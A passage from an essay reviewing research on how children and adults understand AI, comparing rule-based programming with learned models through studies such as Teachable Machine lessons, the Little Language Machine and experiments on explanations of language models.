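There is less evidence that false beliefs cause people to trust chatbots too much. *How do people think AI works?* argues that people who think chatbots draw on a database of verified facts are likely to place unwarranted trust in the answers. This is plausible, but the survey figures don't show that people with this belief trusted the answers most. Only 51% of the adults surveyed knew that AI can make things up, and regular users were about as likely to know this as non-users (49% against 52%).

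The Copilot users are a counterexample, because they thought the product summarised search results but still knew they had to check what it told them. One said that if an answer looked interesting, "I'll go and look deeper in the traditional way, Google". Many of them checked the answers with the same search engines they believed had produced them. This was still sensible, because if a search finds no trace of a restaurant, the restaurant may not exist.

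People also trust conventional programs too much. O'Brien and colleagues cite research on spreadsheets in which people were far more likely to accept a wrong result than to reject a right one. Merely seeing the spreadsheet produce numbers made people more confident. They also cite a study in which beginning programmers assumed that code from a language model was correct, even after hearing that it might contain bugs. If people trust whatever a computer displays, telling them that a program learned from data may not be enough to make them careful.

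The best experimental evidence that understanding helps comes from Kulesza and colleagues, who built an internet radio service that recommended songs. Users could rate a song, say that it was too mellow, or tell a station to prefer garage rock. The 62 participants were aged 18 to 35, and only one knew any computer science. All had a 15-minute lesson on using the service. A randomly chosen half then had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it used people's descriptions of artists to judge their similarity, and where those descriptions came from.

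Participants then answered six questions about what to do in situations such as wanting more music like the Beatles. Each question was worth 1 to 4 points, depending on how many alternatives the person could rule out. Right answers added points and wrong answers subtracted them, so total scores could run from -24 to 24. The group with the longer lesson scored significantly higher, and still did after everyone had used the service at home for five days. Neither group's average changed significantly over those days, so five days of use taught participants less than a quarter of an hour of explanation had. This is further evidence that use alone teaches people little.

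Kulesza and colleagues also found that the people whose understanding improved most during the study were significantly more likely to get the radio to play what they wanted. This result matters most for the argument, but it is weaker than the first because the researchers randomly assigned only the lessons, not how much each person improved. People who cared more about music may have experimented more with the controls, and so learned more and ended up with better stations.

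The longer lesson also taught much more than the difference between rules and learning. Participants learned which features the radio used and what each control would change, which could have helped them even if programmers had set every weight by hand. To test whether the distinction itself matters, researchers would have to teach two groups the same facts about what a chatbot can do and where it fails, but tell only one group that the chatbot's behaviour came from training. Both groups could then try to handle failures the lesson hadn't covered.

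People who correctly understand what an algorithm is doing usually predict its behaviour better, but some people predict it well without that understanding. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants whose mental model fully matched an algorithm's real objective predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy, and those with a close match reached 90%. But most participants in nearly every version of the experiment had some other model, and 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of the behaviour correctly with a model that had little or nothing to do with the real objective.

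The belief that a chatbot is a search engine can also lead to correct predictions. While the chatbot is searching the web, a user who holds this belief will correctly expect up-to-date answers and working links. The belief misleads the user when the same chatbot answers without searching, because it gives no reason to expect that the chatbot might make up a court case.

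## Teaching by comparing rules with examples

Programming lessons may help explain why people think a chatbot follows rules that somebody wrote. When a child makes a game in Scratch, a language in which programs are built from snap-together blocks, the computer does exactly what each block specifies, in order. If the cat on the screen walks the wrong way, one of the blocks is wrong. A child who expects a language model to work the same way will look for a faulty rule behind its mistakes, when nobody wrote such a rule.

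A *notional machine* is the simplified account of a computer that teachers want learners to hold. For the "free" filter, it could be a clerk who reads a message, checks it for one word and goes to one of two lines. Learners who have this picture can predict what the program will do before they run it. Whyte and colleagues take two notional machines from Shapiro, Fiebrink and Norvig: the "classical logical computer", whose steps people can check, and the "statistical model", which people judge by how well it performs. Tedre and colleagues found much research on how to teach the first and very little on the second.

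Pupils may apply the first notional machine to everything. Whyte and colleagues think that pupils who have learned to expect programs they can inspect and verify may struggle with programs they can't. That is plausible, but programming lessons can't be the main source of the belief in written rules. In the Searchlight survey, older adults were especially likely to choose the answer about programmers' rules, and few of them would have learned programming at school.

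### CT 1.0 and CT 2.0

*Computational thinking*, or CT, is the skill of setting out a problem so that a computer can solve it. Matti Tedre and his colleagues call the kind that goes with conventional programming CT 1.0 and the kind that goes with machine learning CT 2.0. This table combines their review of machine learning in schools with the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Computational Thinking 2.0*, a short guide for teachers:

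| | CT 1.0 | CT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | Break it into smaller tasks and write steps for each | Collect, clean and label data, then train a model |
| Recognising a cat | Write rules about whiskers and pointy ears | Supply many pictures of cats |
| Following what happens | Trace the program line by line | Compare inputs with outputs |
| Judging the result | The program is correct or incorrect | The model works well enough, or doesn't |
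| Fixing a failure | Find the faulty line | Improve the data, change the settings and test again |
| Trial and error | A bad habit | A normal part of the work |

The first two rows show what the pupil has to work out. In CT 1.0 it is what makes something a cat. In CT 2.0 it is which pictures to give the model, and the pupil may never put into words how a cat differs from a fox.

The last row may be the hardest for a pupil who has done well at programming. According to the Raspberry Pi Foundation, teachers ask pupils to trace each line of a program and predict what it will do, rather than write programs by trial and error. Tedre and colleagues describe training an opaque model as ultimately a trial-and-error search for settings and features that work. A pupil who waits to understand every weight before changing anything will never finish training the model.

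On the row about judging results, the Foundation's guide explains that correctness in CT 2.0 is a matter of degree, and gives the example of a model that labels a picture as a cat with 95% confidence. But the 95% is the model's score for one answer, and a model can give a wrong answer a high score. To decide whether the model works well enough, a developer needs to know its accuracy across many pictures.

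The rows on tracing and fixing describe large neural networks better than learned programs in general. Pupils can trace the three-weight spam filter on paper, for example. Some conventional programs don't fit the first column either. Tedre and colleagues mention robot football, which schools taught long before machine learning became popular there. No team of robots is "correct", and pupils judge a program by how often it wins. The table is best read as a comparison between a typical Scratch project and a typical image classifier.

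Teachers also have to decide whether CT 1.0 should come first. Tedre and colleagues want educators to abandon the belief that rule-based programming is central to the next computational thinking, though they also describe machine learning as adding to it rather than replacing it. A reader of the Foundation's article argued that CT 1.0 must come first because people use it to write the programs that do the learning. Jane Waite, the article's author, agreed and suggested that CT 2.0 should perhaps have been called "CT1.0plus".

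### What 84 studies taught

Whyte and colleagues reviewed 84 studies, published between 2019 and 2024, in which school-age learners worked with data. They classified each activity by whether it used written rules or data, and by whether learners could see how the result worked. The raters agreed strongly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

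| What learners worked with | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One class only | 57 | Analysing data in a mathematics lesson |
| Written rules, then clear data-driven models | 11 | Looking for words that show whether a dessert review is positive, then improving a model that classifies reviews |
| Clear data-driven models, then opaque ones | 5 | Fitting a line to temperatures, then predicting the weather with a more complex model |
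| Written rules, then opaque data-driven models | 9 | Writing rules in Scratch, then training a model |
| All three | 2 | Identifying leaves |

Of the 57 studies that covered only one class, 36 used clear data-driven activities, 20 used opaque ones and one used written rules. Whyte and colleagues call the nine studies in the fourth row "jumping". They think learners who jump miss the chance to see how data shapes a model, and may then treat its answers as more certain than they are. They call the two studies that covered all three classes "bridging", and suggest that such lessons might deepen learners' understanding. They don't claim that any route is best.

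They also conclude from the small number of bridging studies that schools don't commonly teach the distinction between rules and data. The numbers support a weaker conclusion, because learners also met both rules and data-driven models in the 11 studies that kept everything clear and in the nine that jumped. With the two bridging studies, that makes 22 of the 84, or about a quarter.

Even that figure is weak evidence about ordinary schools. The review covered published research and left out curricula and teaching materials, so it could miss a lesson that thousands of teachers use. More than half of the studies came from the United States. The reviewers were looking for work with data, so they would have had no reason to include most programming lessons, which explains why only one study used written rules alone.

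"Data-driven" is also broader here than "learned", because it includes activities in which pupils themselves draw charts or look for patterns in a table. So some of the 36 studies may have taught pupils to reason about data without showing them a learned program.

The Raspberry Pi Foundation, whose researchers carried out the review, describes most of the data-driven activities as opaque. But in the published counts, 54 studies had a clear data-driven activity and 36 had an opaque one, including studies that covered several classes. The Foundation may have counted individual activities rather than studies, since one study could contain several.

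The reviewers found no activity in which pupils worked with written rules that nobody could understand. Pupils who see rules only in ten-line programs could easily conclude that conventional programs are always clear, and these lessons would not have prepared them for Horizon.

The review's most important limit is that it counted what the lessons contained and did not measure what anyone learned from them. It therefore could not show whether bridging works, even if every study had been a bridging study.

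### Leaves

*What Type of Leaf is It?* (Napierala, Grey and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the two bridging lessons, with materials for German primary schools. As Whyte and colleagues describe the lesson, children first study pictures of leaves to find features that tell the types apart, then build a decision tree by hand. Finally, they discuss how an app called Seek identifies plants from photographs and where it fails.

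A child's tree might look like this:

```
if the leaf is a needle:
    it is a pine
otherwise, if the edge has lobes:
    it is an oak
otherwise:
    it is a beech
```

A maple leaf has lobes, so this decision tree classifies it as an oak. The child can see which question caused the mistake and add another about whether the lobes are pointed. If the Seek app makes the same mistake, the child has no question to add, and someone would have to find out whether the app was trained on enough photos of maples.

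The lesson's order is useful because the children look at examples before they write any rules. Their tree is still a conventional program, because they chose its questions themselves. This shows them that the difference between the two kinds of program isn't simply whether examples were involved.

Napierala and colleagues tried the materials in one primary class, and student teachers used them during a teaching placement. These trials can show whether children can do the activities, but not how much the comparison adds to their understanding.

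The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Lesson 4* makes the comparison even closer. Pupils use a decision tree, create one, and then see machine learning create one. Both programs are trees, so pupils can't explain the difference by saying that one is readable and the other is a mysterious network. Biolab's *Prediction Models* describes a similar activity, in which pupils discover rules for sorting things and the teacher helps them rewrite the rules as a tree. These lessons separate how a program was made from the form it takes, which most of the others don't.

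### Experience AI

*Lesson 4* belongs to Experience AI, a set of lessons that teachers can download for free. An earlier lesson, in the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Module 1*, is about the difference between rule-based and data-driven ways of developing an application. By the end, pupils should be able to describe that difference, machine learning's role in creating a model, and how data affects the model's output.

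The lesson starts with "The intelligent piece of paper", a well-known classroom activity in which a sheet of paper carries instructions for playing noughts and crosses. Anyone who follows them will never lose, even without understanding why the moves work. The instructions are a conventional program, carried out by a person instead of a computer. The class then moves on to data-driven systems and problems that people solve with machine learning, with an optional activity on predicting emojis.

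The opening has an advantage over a Scratch project because it shows that written rules can look intelligent too. Without seeing this, pupils might conclude that any program that seems clever must have learned from data. The Foundation publishes the lesson's aims and activities but no test results, so it is unknown whether pupils learn the distinction.

### Taps, sandwiches and a blue can

Shamir and Levin have published more measurements than anyone else who teaches this contrast. Their 2022 paper, *Teaching machine learning in elementary school*, describes two 12-hour online courses for 12-year-olds in Israel. Both courses began with a module on how machine learning differs from rule-based programming. The children first wrote ordinary algorithms and saw that these gave uniform results. They then looked at mistakes made by programs that had learned from data, and talked to a chatbot called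 Mitsuku to decide whether it could pass for a person.

If all the written programs in this introduction work and all the learned ones make mistakes, a child may wrongly conclude that written programs are the reliable kind. Mitsuku was also an odd choice because it relied mainly on rules its author had written by hand, which made it more like ELIZA than ChatGPT.

After a second module, in which everyone trained a model to sort pictures, the courses diverged. Eleven children made a "data-driven" system by choosing categories and supplying examples. The other seven made what Shamir and Levin call a "rule-driven" system, a single artificial neuron that controlled a simulated water pipe with two taps. In one version, water should flow only if both taps were open, and in another, it should flow if either tap was open. The children wrote the neuron's program, gave it a table of correct answers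 and watched its weight change as it made mistakes.

So the "rule-driven" system learned. With the spam filter's correction procedure, a neuron that starts with both weights at 0 learns the "either tap" version in at most two corrections and ends with a weight of 1 for each tap. The name is still understandable, because two taps have only four possible combinations of positions and the table gave the right answer for all of them. The children had specified the behaviour completely before the neuron learned it, which is impossible for pictures of cats.

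Whyte and colleagues list this study among the nine that jumped from rules to opaque models, treating the neuron as the rule-based part. But different children did the neuron and the data-driven project, so no child moved from one to the other. The difference between the two courses is closer to one described in another paper. *Unpacking Approaches to Learning and Teaching Machine Learning in K-12 Education* (Morales-Navarro and Kafai, 2024) separates lessons about data, in which pupils create data sets and train and test models, from lessons about the learning algorithm, in which they learn how the procedure behind the model works. A simple contrast between rules and data can hide the second kind of lesson, and pupils may forget that somebody wrote the procedure that turns data into a model.

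In one question on the final test, a system trained to recognise food often fails to recognise sandwiches, and the child has to explain why. One option is that the programmer left a bug. The right answer is that the person who trained the system doesn't like sandwiches and left them out of the pictures. On the set of questions that included this one, the children who worked with data averaged 0.71 out of 1, and those who built the neuron averaged 0.63.

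Another question showed six pictures that a system had learned from, each labelled as belonging in the ocean or not. The four that belonged were all blue. Most of the children predicted that the system would put a blue can in the ocean. They knew that a can doesn't belong there, so they must have been reasoning from the examples, not from a sensible rule. Both groups scored above 0.93 on prediction questions.

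The children did worse at choosing which pictures to remove before training, with scores of 0.35 or less. They also didn't fully understand that they shouldn't test a model on the pictures it was trained on.

Shamir and Levin conclude that the children learned the difference between rule-driven and data-driven programming, but they report no separate score for it. The study had 18 volunteers and no group that skipped the opening comparison, so its results can't show whether that comparison helped. The children might have answered the question about the can just as well without it, after training a few models.

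Shamir, Wellner and Levin's *Postphenomenological Studies of Machine Learning Education in Elementary School*, one of the larger studies that followed, describes two 60-hour courses in Israeli schools. One taught 222 pupils to build simulations from rules. The other introduced 209 pupils to how machine-learning systems differ from rule-based programs, then taught them to build machine-learning systems of their own. The researchers interviewed some interested pupils from each course about their projects and what technology meant to them. Pupils from both courses were proud of what they had made, but only those from the machine-learning course brought up technology as a threat, asking, for example, whether a machine-learning system could destroy humanity.

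This study does not show whether comparing rules with examples helps pupils understand the difference between the two kinds of program. The pupils had chosen their own courses, the interviews did not test whether they understood the difference, and neither course taught machine learning without the comparison.

*Cultivating machine learning-related computational thinking in elementary school* (Shamir and Levin, 2026) reports on a year-long course for 209 pupils aged 11 and 12, possibly the same ones. The pupils' understanding of machine-learning concepts improved substantially and significantly. This is good evidence that children this age can learn the subject, but it doesn't show which part of the course was responsible.

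### Does the comparison itself help?

No controlled study seems to have established whether the comparison itself helps pupils learn. Every course that includes it spends time on it, and pupils might learn as much by spending that time with a model. The internet radio experiment by Kulesza and colleagues had the same weakness, because the group that understood the radio better had also received twice as much teaching.

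A fair test would randomly assign classes to two courses of equal length. In both courses, pupils would train the same model to recognise leaves. Before that, pupils in one course would write a decision tree for the same leaves, while pupils in the other would train an extra model. Any difference at the end would then be due to the comparison, or at least to writing rules, and not to extra time.

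The final test would need questions about both kinds of program. The sandwich question is a good one, but a pupil who has only learned to blame the data will get it right. If that pupil also blames the data when a calculator adds up a bill wrongly, the lesson has only replaced one notional machine with another. A second test some months later would show whether pupils retain the distinction.

Until someone does this, the case for the comparison rests on what pupils can learn from each half. Pupils who try to write rules for recognising a cat soon see why people use examples instead, which they wouldn't learn from training a second model. But the comparison takes time from a crowded timetable, and a teacher who is unsure of the subject may pass on the idea that written programs are always clear and correct.

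### Products that mix both

Another objection is that teaching a sharp contrast between the two kinds of program gives pupils a false picture of the software they use, because most products combine both. Pupils may leave the lesson asking whether an app is rule-based or data-driven, a question that usually has no single answer.

Pupils can still apply the contrast to the parts of a product. One project from Shamir and Levin's data-driven course would be ideal for this. The program guessed from a sentence someone typed whether that person was a fan of the video game Minecraft or Fortnite. A child supplied example sentences about each game, and IBM's Watson software trained a model on them. The child then programmed a cartoon egg in Scratch to ask for a sentence, send it to the model and display the model's guess with its probability.

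A teacher could ask the class what to change when something goes wrong. If the egg asks its question twice, the fault is in the Scratch blocks. If it mistakes a Minecraft fan for a Fortnite fan, the model may need more example sentences. But the blocks could also cause the second fault, for instance by sending the model only the first word of each sentence. To find out, the pupils would have to check what the model received, and adding examples first could waste the whole lesson.

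## Teaching by training a model, and by explanation alone

Pupils can also learn where a program's behaviour comes from by training one themselves, without writing any rules first. Teachable Machine, a free website from Google, lets them do this in a few minutes with a webcam. Other lessons only explain how training works, and this may be all the teaching most adults ever get.

### What a learner does in Teachable Machine

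Suppose a girl wants the computer to tell a mug from an apple. She makes two categories, named "mug" and "apple". She holds the mug in front of the webcam while the website records a few dozen pictures, then does the same with the apple. She presses a button, waits while the website trains a model, and holds up the mug again. Two bars on the screen show how the model divides 100% between the categories.

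The model works until she carries the laptop into the kitchen, where it labels the mug an apple. She had recorded the mug against a white wall and the apple against a bookshelf, and the kitchen shelves look more like the bookshelf. To check whether the background is the cause, she can hold the apple against the white wall. If the model labels it a mug, the background is probably the cause. She then records both objects in several rooms and trains the model again.

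| Step | What it can show her | What she still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Collect examples | She can describe a mug with pictures instead of rules | The pictures used in earlier training |
| Train | The program's behaviour changes although she edits no code | Which weights change, and how |
| Test | The model can be wrong about a new picture | How it calculates the percentages |
| Find a failure | A program can fail without a faulty line | Which features of the picture caused the failure |
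| Change the examples | Better examples can repair the failure | Which other pictures the new model gets wrong |

In the first row, a few dozen pictures are enough only because the website starts with a network that engineers had already trained on a large collection of other pictures. The girl's own pictures train a small part at the end of that network. The earlier training is easy to overlook, so she could easily conclude that forty pictures are enough to teach a computer to see.

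Similar failures happen in real classes. Tedre and colleagues describe children whose program for recognising moods stopped working when the place and background changed. Another group's app for telling boys' voices from girls' was unreliable because boys and girls of primary-school age sound much alike, and more recordings might not have helped.

In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, 14 children aged 7 to 13 trained image classifiers and tested each other's. Swapping models is a good idea because someone who always holds a mug by its handle may never think to test the classifier with the mug held any other way.

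These activities show pupils only programs that learn from data. Tedre and colleagues point out that pupils who use Teachable Machine don't learn about conditions or loops, so a pupil who has never programmed has no rule-based program to compare the model with.

### Which steps children need to do themselves

Hitron, Orlev and colleagues (2019), in *Can Children Understand Machine Learning Concepts?*, tested how much of the machine learning process children have to carry out to understand it. Thirty children aged 10 to 13 used a stick with a motion sensor. Ten of them recorded and labelled gestures, tested whether the system recognised new ones, and could go back to improve their examples. Of the others, one group labelled gestures but never tested the result, and another tested a system that the researchers had trained.

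The children had to make the system recognise the absence of movement, then a circle, then both a circle and a square. The software always put a movement into one of its existing categories. If a child recorded only circles, the software would classify every movement as a circle, so the child also had to record movements that weren't circles.

Before and after the activity, the researchers asked the children how two other systems worked. One recognised tennis strokes, and the other was either a smart speaker that recognised voices or a self-driving car. The researchers counted how many children mentioned each of three ideas. These are the results for the ten children who both labelled and tested:

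| Idea | Tennis, before | Tennis, after | Speaker or car, before | Speaker or car, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system needs many examples | 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| The examples should vary | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| It also needs examples of other things | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In the other two groups, none of these counts rose by more than one child. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for both kinds of system (p < .01).

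The children who only tested a finished system were in much the same position as ordinary users, so it isn't surprising that they learned little. The children who only labelled had supplied all the examples, but they never saw the system fail, so they had little reason to think about whether the examples were good enough.

The study was small, and the researchers recruited the children at a coding event and through people they knew. The full activity also had more steps, so extra time may explain some of the difference. A researcher could also tell a child who got stuck that the device "knows only what you trained it to know", which is a large part of the lesson.

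Even children in the successful group didn't always apply the ideas to another system. All ten mentioned all three ideas when they described what they had just done, but only three children mentioned examples of other things when they explained the tennis system.

The test also couldn't show whether the children had learned to tell the two kinds of program apart, because the researchers gave credit only for answers about examples. Before the activity, one child explained that a self-driving car has lasers and stops if a laser hits something. That is a written rule, and a real car could well contain one, but the answer earned no credit. A child who had learned to say "people showed it lots of examples" about every machine would have scored well.

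The interviews afterwards provide a little evidence on this. Eight of the ten children thought of at least one new use for machine learning that would need examples, such as recognising swimming strokes. Another child suggested a device that detects when a bird's food bowl is empty, which a weighing scale and one written rule could do.

### Training a small language model

Training a language model usually takes far more computing power than a school has. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) presents the Little Language Machine, a website that trains a very small language model on a student's laptop. One version has 4 million weights. The student chooses some text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and starts the training. The model produces random characters at first, and its output becomes more coherent within minutes. Students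 can see what a model does before any training, which Teachable Machine doesn't show.

Pope and Tedre used the website in a compulsory first-year computing course at a Finnish university, before the course had covered machine learning. Students first answered two open questions about how and why language models sometimes produce text that is wrong, implausible or nonsensical. For homework, they trained models on different texts, watched how the output changed and wrote about what they saw. Then they answered the same questions again. 162 students completed every step and agreed to take part in the research.

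The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Many now wrote that the model had too little data or training. Some students had thought that the model failed to search the web, or that it mistranslated English results into Finnish. Mentions of these misconceptions fell from 37 to 10.

The rise is too large to be chance, although Pope and Tedre checked this with a test designed for two separate groups of people (z = 5.09, p < .001), and the same students had answered both times. A test for repeated answers looks at how many students changed their minds in each direction. The researchers counted 20 mentions of training data before the activity and 62 after it. If each mention came from a different student, the least favourable possibility is that all 20 dropped the explanation and 62 others adopted it. That gives

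z = (62 - 20) / √(62 + 20) ≈ 4.6

which is still well above the usual threshold of about 2.

It is less certain that training a model caused the change, because no comparison group answered the questions twice without training one. The first set of questions may have made some students curious enough to look up the answer. The website also gives strong hints. An indicator shows whether there is enough text for the chosen model, and an automatic evaluation encourages students to think about the amount of data and the training time. The whole activity took a week, so the second set of answers doesn't measure what students remembered months later.

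The new explanations also fit the Little Language Machine better than they fit ChatGPT. A model trained on Shakespeare for five minutes writes nonsense because it has had too little text and training. When a large model invents a court case, a shortage of text is at most part of the reason, because likely text can still be false. Some students may have learned a correct lesson about the small model and mistakenly applied it to large models too.

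After the activity, 62% of the students still didn't mention training data. Some of them were still right, since Pope and Tedre counted explanations about the model's predictive, partly random nature separately. A failed web search can also be the right explanation for an error if the product searches the web.

Pope and Tedre's pilot study is encouraging. To find out whether training a model matters, they could have half of the next class spend the same amount of time studying a written explanation instead of training one, and test everyone again at the end of the year.

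### Learning the steps without the mechanism

Someone can learn to collect pictures, press "train" and improve the pictures without any idea what the button does. Tedre and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since making a tool easier for beginners means hiding more of the mechanism. Lane, who runs a website where children train models, writes in *Explaining ML with neural networks* that he has seen them learn a lot by experimenting, but wants the site to do more to explain how the technology works.

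Pupils don't need to know the correction procedure to understand that a program's behaviour came from examples. But if they know nothing about the mechanism, they may imagine a database instead. The girl with the mug might think the computer recognises mugs by storing the pictures she recorded and looking for the closest match. Nothing she did in Teachable Machine would have shown her that it doesn't.

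A child in the study by Hitron and colleagues expressed this idea too, saying before the activity that a self-driving car has "huge databases of photos" and compares what it sees with them. The researchers counted this as an accurate explanation, and it was a fair description of their own gesture software, which compared new movements with recorded ones. But a neural network has no collection of photos to search, so this test couldn't distinguish children who understood training from children who thought the program stored answers.

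The Little Language Machine offers a simple way to challenge that belief. A student can search the training text for a sentence the model has written. If the sentence isn't there, the model can't have copied it from the text.

Older pupils can also build a model themselves. Tedre and colleagues report that high-school students in optional programming classes wrote an object-recognition system from scratch, which was feasible because the system used very few features.

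### The machine as a pupil

Lessons like these often ask children to "teach" the computer. Turing also compared his proposed learning machine to a child. This language risks leading children to see the machine as a pupil that listens, understands and tries its best.

Druga and Ko (2021), in *How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change when training and coding*, tracked children's views of machines over a longer course, lasting four weeks. The 52 children, aged 7 to 12, trained models to recognise funny and serious messages, the hand signs for rock, paper and scissors, and commands for switching lights on and off. They then used the models in programs they built from blocks. At the start and end, they used stickers to answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" to questions about the voice assistant Alexa and two robots, Jibo and Cozmo.

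The comparison covers three of the four places where the course ran, because the researchers cancelled the last session at the fourth due to snow. By the end, children were significantly more likely to say that the machine would not remember them (p = .004). They were also less sure that it was friendly (p = .017). Druga and Ko also call this second change significant, but its p-value is above the .01 threshold they had set because they were testing five questions. Answers to the other three questions, including whether the machine was smart, didn't change significantly.

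More sceptical answers aren't always more accurate. "Yes, it will remember me" was a reasonable answer, because Jibo could learn to recognise faces and, as an eight-year-old pointed out, people could tell Alexa their name and ask it to remember them.

The children's comments give a better idea of how their thinking changed. One six-year-old had believed that computers "knew stuff" as soon as somebody invented them, and was surprised to find out that they "got taught". That child had moved from a belief in innate intelligence towards the idea of learning from data. But others said a robot was friendly because people had programmed it to be, which is closer to a belief in written rules. The study had no comparison group, and because the children had both trained models and written programs, it can't show which activity led to which explanation.

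Thinking of the machine as a pupil sometimes helped. A nine-year-old reasoned that if someone kept showing a robot different faces and calling each one the real face, it "would be really mixed up". The spam filter has the same problem when two people label the same message differently.

At other times, the children gave the machine human motives. When Alexa didn't play a song, one explanation was that "she did not listen". A child who thinks this may repeat the request more firmly instead of wondering which examples the program learned from. Druga and Ko found that children still attributed human qualities to the machines after the course, although they often trusted the machines' intelligence less.

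Younger children may be especially likely to do this. In *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), preschool children trained and played with social robots. Afterwards, the younger children saw robots more as toys that were smarter than themselves, while the older children saw them more as people who were less smart than themselves. The older children's view fits the idea of a robot as a pupil, but it may have come from the robots' sociable design rather than from any talk of teaching. The children also understood systems based on written knowledge better than machine learning, so wording isn't the only difficulty.

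### Five minutes of explanation

The internet radio experiment by Kulesza and colleagues showed that 15 minutes of explanation can improve people's understanding of a learned program. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tried something much shorter. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video:

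| Video | How it presented language models |
|---|---|
| Machine | As systems whose inner workings produce text, with an explanation of how |
| Tool | As something people use for suitable tasks |
| Companion | As potential social partners with intentions |

Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The machine video didn't measurably change these ratings.

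Watching the explanation made people feel better about language models. Those who watched it rated their overall feelings at 4.98, compared with 4.48 for those who watched nothing. They were also more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). This might discourage teachers who hope that explaining the mechanism will make people more wary.

One reason the machine video didn't lower the ratings of mental capacities may be that some were already very low. Outside the companion group, ratings of emotional capacities averaged only 1.62. Ratings of cognitive capacities, such as knowing things and doing computations, were much higher, at 4.47, but it isn't obvious that a better understanding should lower them, since a language model does do computations.

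In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions after reading answers from an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. According to one answer, for example, people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but diving there was also completely banned.

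People agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But those who watched the machine video agreed with only 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all the groups. Their agreement fell significantly more in response to contradictions than it did among people who watched no video (p = .004). So the mechanistic explanation may have helped people notice when an answer didn't make sense.

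The experiment couldn't show whether it helped them spot a false but consistent answer, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that few people could answer from their own knowledge. Across all the groups, people agreed with 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its correct ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The experiment also doesn't show whether explanation teaches people the difference between written rules and learning. All three videos contained the same short introduction to how language models learn from data, so comparing the videos can't show its effect. Comparing viewers with the people who watched nothing can't isolate that effect either, because those people also missed the rest of the video. None of the ratings measured where people thought a model's behaviour comes from, so someone could have watched the machine video, still believed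 that programmers wrote the rules, and given the same ratings.

### Grown like wheat

A comparison can be even shorter than a video. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described AI systems as grown rather than built. Ruby (2026) develops a similar idea for a general audience in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*. An engineer who designs a car knows what each part is for and could explain them all, given enough time. Ruby considers wheat, horses and dogs technologies too, because people shaped them to suit their needs, but nobody assembled them from parts. Ruby thinks AI is more like them than like a car.

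The comparison between training and early wheat farming correctly shows that people can shape something without designing its details. Early farmers sowed grain from the plants they had harvested, which favoured plants whose grain stayed on the stalk. Over many generations this changed the wheat, although the farmers knew nothing about its genes. Training likewise favours whatever weights improve the objective, and nobody has to work them out beforehand. A reader who thinks programmers typed in a chatbot's answers can learn from the comparison that they didn't, without first learning what a weight is.

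But "grown" also suggests that the process happens by itself once someone has planted the seed. People wrote the procedure that corrects a model's weights, whereas nobody wrote the instructions by which a wheat plant grows. A model also doesn't usually get bigger during training. The spam filter had three weights throughout, and only their values changed.

Living things are also a poor guide to what happens after training. A horse keeps learning from its rider, while most language models' weights stay fixed as people use them. Developers can also restore an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, whereas a farmer can't turn this year's crop back into last year's.

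The contrast with cars causes a different problem, because it confuses where something came from with how well people understand it. People wrote some climate models that even their developers can't fully follow, while the delivery formula came from data and anyone can read it. A reader who learns that engineers understand only what people build may wrongly conclude that those climate models are well understood and the formula isn't.

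In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) argues that the words people use for computer systems distort their understanding and misdirect public concern. Sinha mainly criticizes talk of superintelligent machines escaping human control, but comparing AI to a horse could also encourage people to imagine a creature with wishes of its own. The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives this argument some support, since calling language models companions raised people's ratings of the models' mental capacities. However, calling them machines or tools barely changed those ratings, so a new description doesn't always change what people believe.

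Nobody seems to have tested whether comparing AI to something grown helps readers. A test could give one group the wheat comparison and another an equally long, plain description of training. Both groups would then say whether a programmer could fix a chatbot's mistake by changing one line, and whether the chatbot learns from every conversation it has. I expect the comparison would help with the first question, but it might make people more likely to get the second wrong.
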